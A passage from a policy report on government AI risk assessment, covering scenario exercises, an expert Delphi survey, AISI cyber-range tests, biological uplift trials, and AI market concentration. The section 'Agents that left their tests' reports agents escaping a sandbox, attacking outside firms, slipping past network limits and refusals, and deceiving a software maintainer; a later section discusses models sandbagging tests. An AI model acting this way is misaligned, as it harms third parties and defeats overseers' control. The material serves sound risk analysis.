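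They argue that even a 5% chance of such systems within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan. This argument is convincing for planning, which is cheap, but a worldwide halt would be very expensive, so the case for one depends heavily on whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

It is unclear how much official support these ideas have. Participants spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed to them, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that their text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. A contributor to a forum published by RAS-NSA (2026), a Canadian network of security researchers, has since cited the exercise and argued that Canada needs to plan for human-level AI even if it doesn't build any. But in *Policy Forum Politique* (2026), RAS-NSA's editors observe that the national AI strategy of June 2026 did not address security or military questions.

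Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's own foresight office, helped to run the Ottawa workshop, then published four scenarios in *Foresight on AI* (2026) that are very different from the workshop's. They concern everyday life, and nobody builds a superintelligence in any of them. An AI assistant trades away a family's biometric data for a pizza coupon. A woman can't rent a flat, apparently because landlords' software rejects her over the brother who looks after her son at night. An official who read only one of the two sets would get a very incomplete idea of what Canada should worry about.

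### Asking 272 experts for numbers

Scenarios can leave out probabilities, but a minister with a limited budget will want them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to estimate the harm from 24 AI risks between late 2025 and late 2030.

They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and may revise their answers after seeing how others answered and why. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

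The experts made their estimates under two assumptions about policy. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the average estimates for the categories closest to the four risks that governments worry about most.

| Risk | Closest category in the study | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
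|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Public safety | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| International security | Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Trust in information | False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

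The match is imperfect because "false information" covers mistakes that AI systems spread by accident, while deliberate disinformation is a separate category. Among all respondents, 22% named disinformation as one of their three greatest concerns, and almost as many named the loss of a shared sense of reality.

Experts expected practical measures to more than halve the danger from competition, but to reduce the danger from centralised power by only about two-fifths. One expert's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits. These figures aren't evidence for any particular law, because each expert may have imagined different policies. The researchers described the measures in a single sentence to avoid influencing the estimates.

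Adding up the percentages would be a mistake. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63% if the five risks were independent, but 21.5% if they were five descriptions of the same catastrophe. The categories overlap, since a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both public safety rows. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint estimate and warn readers not to infer one.

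The intervals show only how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. If the whole profession is too pessimistic or too complacent, the true figure could be far outside them.

The choice of experts can also affect the results. Some nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Among those who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe and only two were in Africa. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, and twelve said they worked in government. Each person rated only the risks they said they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks.

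People who study AI risk don't necessarily have a record of accurate forecasting. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than forecasters with good records do. In tournaments that included such forecasters, estimates for AI catastrophes by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. However, the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly than the specialists' estimates did, with one using a threshold of 800 million deaths, so the gap does not show which group is right.

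The definition of catastrophe probably accounts for some of the high numbers. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count the same as a war that killed a million people. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. To use these figures, a government would need to know how many experts were thinking about money and how many about deaths.

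The ranking may be more useful than the percentages, but only as a rough guide. The five risks in the table are nearly tied, with average severity scores from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Weapons and cyberattacks, along with centralised power, stand out because they came near the top both when specialists scored severity and when all the experts named their greatest concerns.

### What the international panels may say

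Scientific panels review the evidence behind the beliefs that expert surveys record. The countries at the Bletchley summit asked for the series that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the report's advisory panel, but the independent writers had full discretion over the content. Governments could therefore comment on findings they disliked but could not remove them. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line.

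A minister can learn from the report that a safeguard often fails, but not whether the law should require a better one, because the report recommends no policies.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its first report was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly asked for yearly summaries that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. More countries have a stake in this panel than in the Bletchley series, but its mandate is limited to non-military matters, so it cannot assess AI in weapons or military command. That excludes much of the risk to international security.

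### Checking a forecast from 2023

Expert judgement deserves more trust if it has been right before. In 2023 British officials made predictions with specific dates in the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*. They drew on intelligence assessments and published research, and used some terms to mean standard probability ranges: "highly unlikely" meant 10–20%, "unlikely" meant 25–35%, and "almost certain" meant at least 95%. The table compares six predictions with later events, mostly as the Government Office for Science recorded them in 2026.

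| Possible development | Likelihood given in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress slows | Unlikely | It did not slow |
| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely | They did not, though the Chinese firm DeepSeek ended America's uncontested lead in AI |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | AI automated 80–90% of one Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 |
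| Criminals use AI to create new kinds of malware | "Less likely", with no number | Too vague to score |
| Synthetic media make up a large share of online content by 2026 | "Could", with no number | Too vague to score |
| Threats emerge that nobody anticipated | Almost certain | Several people came to harm after turning to chatbots for emotional support |

Officials' predictions have held up fairly well. They correctly expected progress to continue and commercial developers to stay ahead. They also expected AI to amplify existing threats more than it created new ones. North Korean operatives' use of AI to get jobs fraudulently at large American companies is consistent with this. They did not list emotional dependence on chatbots among the most significant risks, although their definition of safety included people's wellbeing.

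The hacking forecast was right only in a narrow sense. AI did not "fully" automate hacking, and the espionage campaign may have come too late to count against the forecast, since officials said they were looking about 18 months ahead. But a company that relaxed after reading the forecast would have made a mistake, because it needed to know how much human work an attack would still require. By 2025, in at least one case, humans did only 10–20% of the work.

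A single correct forecast is weak evidence of good judgement, because officials who call something unlikely may simply be lucky when it doesn't happen. It would take roughly forty such forecasts to distinguish reliably between events that happen 30% of the time and events that happen half the time. The 2023 assessment contains only a handful that anyone can score. The government could easily improve on this by giving every forecast a numerical probability, an exact date and a threshold that two people would interpret the same way.

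### Do guesses gain too much authority?

Critics of scenarios and surveys worry that a guess looks like knowledge once a government has published it in a table. Scores from the UK Government Office for Science show how this can happen. Its 2026 narratives give the Slow Burn scenario a 3 for distribution and access, but an annex to the same document gives it a 2. For the Augmented Growth scenario, the narrative gives a 5 for global cooperation, while the chart shows about 4. These discrepancies would matter little in a workshop, but they show that the scores are shorthand for a story and should not be used in calculations.

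Detailed stories can also mislead, because each added detail can make a story easier to believe but makes it less likely to come true. If Take-Off depended on three developments, each with a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, its overall probability would be 12.5%. Leaving out the probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because some readers will treat five scenarios as equally likely and others will ignore the ones they dislike.

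The office wants the whole government to use its scenarios as a shared baseline, which would make plans more consistent but could also give every department the same blind spot. One possible blind spot, which the office acknowledges, is the scenarios' general assumption that more capable AI leads to wider use. Laws, costs or public opposition could prevent that, but none of the five scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption.

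These are good reasons to be careful with such work, but not to go without it. A health department that refuses to guess about AI will still sign a ten-year software contract, and its choice will rest on unstated assumptions about the future. If it writes those assumptions down, other people can challenge them. Most of the weaknesses of the Delphi study are easy to find because Saeri and colleagues published their data and a long list of limitations. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the likelihood estimates in its unpublished AI risk register are any better.

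In *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Analysts would identify early signs of each scenario and ask skilled forecasters how likely those signs are. The Government Office for Science already has departments ask what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching, so the method would fit easily into its workshops.

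Suppose, to take an invented example, that officials give Take-Off a 10% chance. They estimate an 80% chance that a leading developer will hand most of its research over to AI by 2028 if the world is heading for Take-Off, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The handover is four times as likely under Take-Off, so if it happens, the odds of Take-Off rise from 1:9 to 4:9 and the probability from 10% to about 31%. Officials who disagreed with the result could say which of the three estimates they would change.

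The method works only for signs that are more likely in one future than in another. It could warn a government about automated research, mass unemployment or access to the best models being limited to a closed group of countries. It could help much less in detecting an AI system that hides its goals. Isolated faults and successful repairs are about as likely whether the system is safe or not, so seeing them would leave the estimate at 10%.

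## Public safety: testing models and tracking attacks

Even when officials can't estimate how likely future harms are, they can run capability evaluations to measure what a model can do today. The best public evidence is on cyber attacks, because testers can simulate a company's network and see at once whether a break-in worked. Researchers can't run a realistic test of a biological weapon, so they give volunteers safer tasks and compare those who have a model's help with those who don't.

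### From a threat to a level of concern

Evaluators begin with a specific threat, such as a gang taking over a company's network. They divide the attack into tasks, such as finding a way in, stealing a password and moving from one computer to the next. Then they build a test around those tasks and run the model on it several times, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

To estimate uplift, the danger a model adds, evaluators compare what an attacker could do with the model and without it. A success rate alone doesn't show this difference. The model may only save skilled hackers time, but it may let beginners do things they couldn't do before. Evaluators also account for the defences that real targets have and for the model's safeguards, since a model that refuses most harmful requests helps fewer attackers.

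Finally, assessors state a level of concern, often by comparing the evidence with a threshold. For example, a model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber security in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote this threshold and decides when its models have reached it, so outside tests are a valuable check.

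### The first success, in April 2026

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It first relied on conversations with the models, then on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model exploits a flaw to find hidden data. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and they took little account of the monitoring that defenders use. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to link many steps together.

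One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

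Three successes in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, but chance alone could easily explain the difference. But the later version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. That range simulates an industrial control system, and no model had solved it before.

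In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody had already given it access. The test simulated a company with no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and that it would need harder test environments to find out.

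### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months on its hardest range, Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It worked with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI had planted in The Last Ones a series of weaknesses for the model to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

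In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the company's network had separate zones for ordinary business, management and research. Administrators used a dedicated computer for sensitive work, and the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research zone.

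AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome for three OpenAI models. The table also includes figures from Zorz and from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
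| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs is much stronger evidence than three in ten. If the true success rate were below about 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

AISI was as worried by the models' methods as by their success rate. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

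The institute also listed many limits. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. A Windows feature that helps protect login details was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company.

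The most awkward of these limits was an error in the range's router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Real companies make such errors too, and finding this one took some skill. But AISI meant to test a complete attack from the outside, and the results don't show that the models could have managed the part they skipped.

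AISI said that the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold. That judgement relies on the second of the two ways to meet the threshold, because the models devised new techniques when given only a general goal. It also depends on what counts as a hardened target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if Irregular's toughest targets had protections that Zero Energy lacked.

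### A network with defenders

Irregular also measured evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Only one of these models solved Zero Energy, and it did so every time it finished, so evasion probably doesn't explain their different results. Attacking a company whose staff monitor its network would test evasion, which had barely improved.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and the model would complete them all if nobody interfered. At each step, defenders have some chance of noticing and stopping the attack. Each attempt costs $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for Zero Energy.

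| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of completing the attack | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | $230 |
| 5% | 19% | $870 |
| 10% | 3.4% | $4,900 |
| 20% | 0.08% | $210,000 |

Fairly good defenders make any one company much safer, but they don't necessarily make the attack unprofitable, because a gang that can try hundreds of companies for $168 each can afford to fail at most of them. Only the cost in the last row begins to deter a criminal who hopes for a ransom of, say, $100,000. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a real model might learn to avoid whatever exposed it. Defenders also need to be working when the attack happens. If the GPT-6.2 Astra runs had begun on a Friday night, a response team that started on Monday morning would have been too late for most of them.

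The public can't use these models with the safeguards off. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for cyber attacks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 59%. But an attack takes much more than one answer, and OpenAI can monitor accounts that keep asking and restrict what they receive.

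In Zero Energy, AISI also did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. An expert might help a model when it gets stuck, while a beginner might get in its way. RAND, an American research organisation, states its view in the title of *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. It also saw one model exploit a different model's progress from an earlier attack, which saved time and money. If a company only partly repairs the damage from one intrusion, the next could therefore be cheaper, and investigators could find it harder to work out who did what.

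### Trials with people: biological weapons

To assess the risk of biological weapons, researchers test people as well as models. In an uplift trial, they randomly divide volunteers into two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use an AI model. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and judges ideally score the results without knowing who had the model. Because the groups are assigned at random, a large enough difference between their results is probably due to the model.

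Results depend heavily on the choice of task. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, describes a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that they were necessary.

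But a plan is much easier to produce than a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners do laboratory tasks that stood in for more dangerous ones. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

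Mid-2025 models evidently did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. Governments worry more about someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one problem, and an average for beginners is a poor guide to how much a model would help that person. Newer models may also give better practical advice, so the result can't show that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

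This uncertainty explains why several companies added safeguards in 2025 before anyone had demonstrated serious uplift. They acted because they could not rule it out, which is a lower standard of proof than showing that it exists, but a reasonable one for a harm that could kill a great many people. As a result, the public can learn little from a stricter safeguard about how much a model would help an attacker.

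### What agencies saw in autumn 2026

Tests of models show what attackers might do, while agencies that respond to attacks see what attackers are doing, usually some weeks later. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software companies had issued security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

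On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the number companies were finding. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The experts' observation and the agency's report may describe different things, since attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws rather than newly found ones. They also show that an agency can be slow to recognise a trend.

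*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the rise to attackers who combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The agency found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, but attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

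Other countries saw increases too. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate was at least seven times as high. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count does not show which ones. An attack on one shared supplier could also produce many reports. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

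The claim that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but not novel fits what the NCSC saw, and other evidence supports it. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The NCSC also argues that if attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, an organisation that installs updates and controls access properly should withstand most attacks.

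But the claim describes ordinary attackers using cheap tools in one autumn. It does not hold for the best models with their safeguards off, since the Astra models did original research in Zero Energy. Agencies also learn mainly about attacks that somebody detects, and a new technique would be most likely to escape notice. The absence of new techniques in their reports is therefore fairly weak evidence that nobody is using any.

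Familiar attacks can still do harm. In the earlier risk register example, tripling the number of groups able to attack a water company raised the likelihood score even though each group was no more skilled than before. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes a similar judgement, that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

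NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also makes a checkable forecast, warning that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It is not directly comparable with the risk register's score for water, because an attack that shut down a water company's office computers for an afternoon could fulfil the forecast, while the register's scenario involves months without reliable water.

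### Agents that left their tests

In these threats, a person uses an AI model to cause harm. In 2026, AI agents also attacked outside organisations without being asked. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, an enclosed environment where the company tests unreleased models. Hundreds of them took part in a cyber attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical accounts of the incident in August.

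OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and stopped it. Later that month it paused training for two weeks, and on 18 August it announced stronger security and monitoring. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task, with no permission to use the internet, found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and paused training again until it had closed the gap and tested the repair.

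Asking a chatbot some questions is a minor offence compared with attacking a company. The incident is still troubling because OpenAI had improved its controls by repairing the weaknesses it knew about, and an agent found another within five weeks.

In September, OpenAI disclosed other incidents that had happened earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that agents had collected public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the regulator's login details or changed its data. The agencies said no private data had been exposed (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*).

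*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, an outside research lab, found that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website. The department found no evidence that the attempt had any effect. Transluce also found suspicious activity on the websites of other federal agencies and several states, but couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

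The Australian case is more contested. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had got around repeated refusals and reached non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but that officials did not believe it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) then found that the site's archived code directed visitors to a place where they needed no password. Neither the government nor OpenAI has released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke in or followed the site's directions.

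AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

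AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters in that test, so no agent broke out of a sandbox. The institute had also made errors in some of the instructions, which in certain runs made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. But agents sometimes went beyond the task even with correct instructions.

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). That rate is not a reliable estimate for other cyber tests with this model, because the agents were not acting independently. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

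Evaluators usually assess misuse by naming an attacker and estimating how much a model would help, so they will miss incidents like these, which had no attacker. Safeguards on the public version don't help either, because many of the agents involved were unreleased or had their filters switched off. AISI concluded that capable agents may cause harm inside research laboratories before the public can use them.

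### Three reasons for caution

A model that recognised a test could fail deliberately to hide its abilities, but it couldn't easily fake a success. The Astra results are therefore better evidence of danger than GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are of safety. However, the router error shows that even a success may not measure what the testers intended.

A model's behaviour is harder to interpret than its capabilities. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If an agent thought the volunteer was fictional, it may have seen its deception as part of a game. The volunteer would still have been deceived, and a system that can't reliably tell a test from the real world poses a separate danger.

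Companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily, but the institute can measure a model's full ability only if the company also switches off the safeguards. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before release, but published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models so far, so they can't show whether those models are unusually dangerous. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models in future.

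Testers must also weigh realism against containment when deciding what a model can access, because a poorly contained test can itself cause harm. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and it admits that it didn't revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. OpenAI describes a different error at Irregular, where a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake and a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website.

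Finally, findings go out of date quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at about 40% of its predecessor's cost. Cheaper open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for much of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which did not get as far.

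If that lag holds, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills could become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. AISI does not predict this, because the open models it tested had yet to match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. But a company that needs a year to replace its old software would have to start before it knows whether this will happen.

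## Concentration of economic and political power

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Anyone defending a computer network can use that time to prepare, but frontier companies can also use it to extend their lead, and governments want to know how much power that lead could bring.

AI could concentrate power in a few firms if they come to supply everyone. It could concentrate power in one country if others run their hospitals and armies on AI which that country controls. Rulers could also gain power by using AI to replace the people whose work and obedience they now depend on. Competition authorities have good figures on markets, but the fears about rulers rest almost entirely on argument, since no government has yet replaced its army or civil service with AI.

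### Why so few companies build frontier models

A developer has to pay for a training run before it can sell the model, and the cost is the same however many customers it gets. The Government Office for Science expects the largest runs to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A billion dollars is $10 per customer for a developer with 100 million customers and $1,000 per customer for one with a million, so a small rival with an equally good model would have to charge far more or lose money.

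Developers also need chips, and Nvidia has 92% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most large models. This figure is only a rough guide to the market for AI compute, because GPUs also run video games and Google designs its own AI chips. Earlier stages of the supply chain are just as concentrated. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machinery these factories need.

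Most AI companies and their customers rent compute from a cloud provider, and switching providers is hard. A hospital that stores its records with one provider, trains its staff on that provider's tools and builds software around them would have to redo much of this work to switch. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes this lock-in in its entry on dominant technology companies and reports that two firms hold 70–90% of the UK cloud market. It adds that a platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, which attracts more users and makes it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

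Officials list familiar consequences, such as higher prices, less innovation and larger data breaches. They also suggest that a few dominant companies could threaten to relocate unless governments offered low taxes and light regulation. This would turn market power into political power, but officials treat it as a long-term uncertainty. They give the government's ambition to secure Britain's first trillion-dollar technology company by 2035 as one example of a remedy. That might make the country less dependent on foreign firms, but it would not obviously reduce the dominance of very large ones.

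A concentrated market can still be fiercely competitive. The Government Office for Science notes that the leading developers release models very often to outdo each other, and that their best models have similar abilities. It expects the frontier to remain highly concentrated until 2030, while many capabilities behind the frontier become commodities, which are cheap and let customers switch suppliers easily.

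A shop that wants AI to answer customers' emails may therefore have dozens of cheap options, while a ministry that needs the best available model for finding software flaws may have two or three. The office cites an estimate that open-weight models match closed ones after about three months. It considers this delay important in a race between developers but almost irrelevant to ordinary users. If the delay grew, more customers would depend on the leading developers. In the Transformation Economy scenario, the delay reaches about 18 months, and two American companies supply most users.

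### Measuring market concentration

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three developers had 40%, 35% and 25% of a market, the index would be 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to large firms. One firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

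Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. If a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, American authorities presume that the merger is illegal, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. The increase equals twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. If the developers with 40% and 25% of the market merged, the index would rise by 2 × 40 × 25 = 2,000 points, from 3,450 to 5,450.

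The threshold is partly a convention. American authorities used 1,800 from 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cautioned that courts might not give market structure as much weight as the 2023 guidelines do.

British officials give no concentration index for cloud computing, but the market shares they report imply a minimum. If two firms together hold 70% of a market, they add least to the index when their shares are equal, which gives 35² + 35² = 2,450.

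| Market | HHI |
|---|---|
| Six equal firms | 1,667 |
| Five equal firms | 2,000 |
| UK cloud computing, 2023 | At least 2,450 |
| Three developers with 40%, 35% and 25% | 3,450 |
| The same market after the first and third merge | 5,450 |
| Graphics processors | At least 8,464 |
| A single firm | 10,000 |

The result depends heavily on what analysts count as the market. Suppose the three developers sell all the frontier models but only 60% of all AI models, and twenty smaller firms sell 2% each. The developers' shares of this wider market are 24%, 21% and 15%, and the index falls from 3,450 to 1,322. A lawyer for one of the three would argue for the wider market. That is the right market for a shop that can answer its emails with any of these models, but not for the ministry, which needs a frontier model to look for software flaws.

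Market shares also don't show whether developers depend on the same supplier. If all three developers rented their compute from one cloud company, a decision by that company could affect every customer in the market, but the index would still be 3,450. The presumption of illegality covers only mergers, so a developer that grew from 40% of the market to 90% by building a better model would not trigger it, though other competition laws might apply.

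The index can't measure political power. Three shampoo makers with the same shares would also score 3,450, but none of them could shut down a foreign ministry's software. Nationality also matters. If all three developers were American, an official in another country who calculated the index by country instead of by company would get 10,000.

### Depending on another country's AI

On 4 June 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched a national AI strategy with a warning about foreign suppliers. "AI could be weaponised against us," he said, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026). He feared that foreign entities could get hold of Canadian data, shape Canadian lives with products that don't reflect the country's values, and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage, while Canada lacked the leverage to push back, according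 to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

Dependence on a foreign AI supplier can give another government power even if nobody intended this at the start. Suppose a Canadian province uses an American model to sort hospital referrals. In the first year, staff can easily return to the old method. Five years later, the people who knew that method have left and other software relies on the model's output. A foreign government with authority over the supplier now has some power over the hospitals, and it might only need to hint at cutting off access during a trade dispute to use that power.

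Such pressure is hard to detect, because its main effect may be that a parliament decides not to pass a law. The Government Office for Science imagines something similar in its Transformation Economy scenario, in which a country's access to the most advanced systems sometimes depends on its alliances, limiting its choices at home.

In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the Government of Canada says the country needs infrastructure under Canadian law that no foreign government can restrict or withdraw. The risk of losing access looked more real eight days after the strategy's launch, when the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

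Canada plans to build important capabilities at home where it can, and to work with allies or buy existing products where it can't. It will build a public supercomputer and support large data centres under Canadian control. Analysis cited by the government suggests that Canadian businesses will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. The partnerships the government is finalising would supply 0.85 gigawatts by then, about 15% of that need, and could later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. Officials expect the largest cloud companies, which are mostly American, to supply much of the rest.

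### Building national capacity or planning an exit

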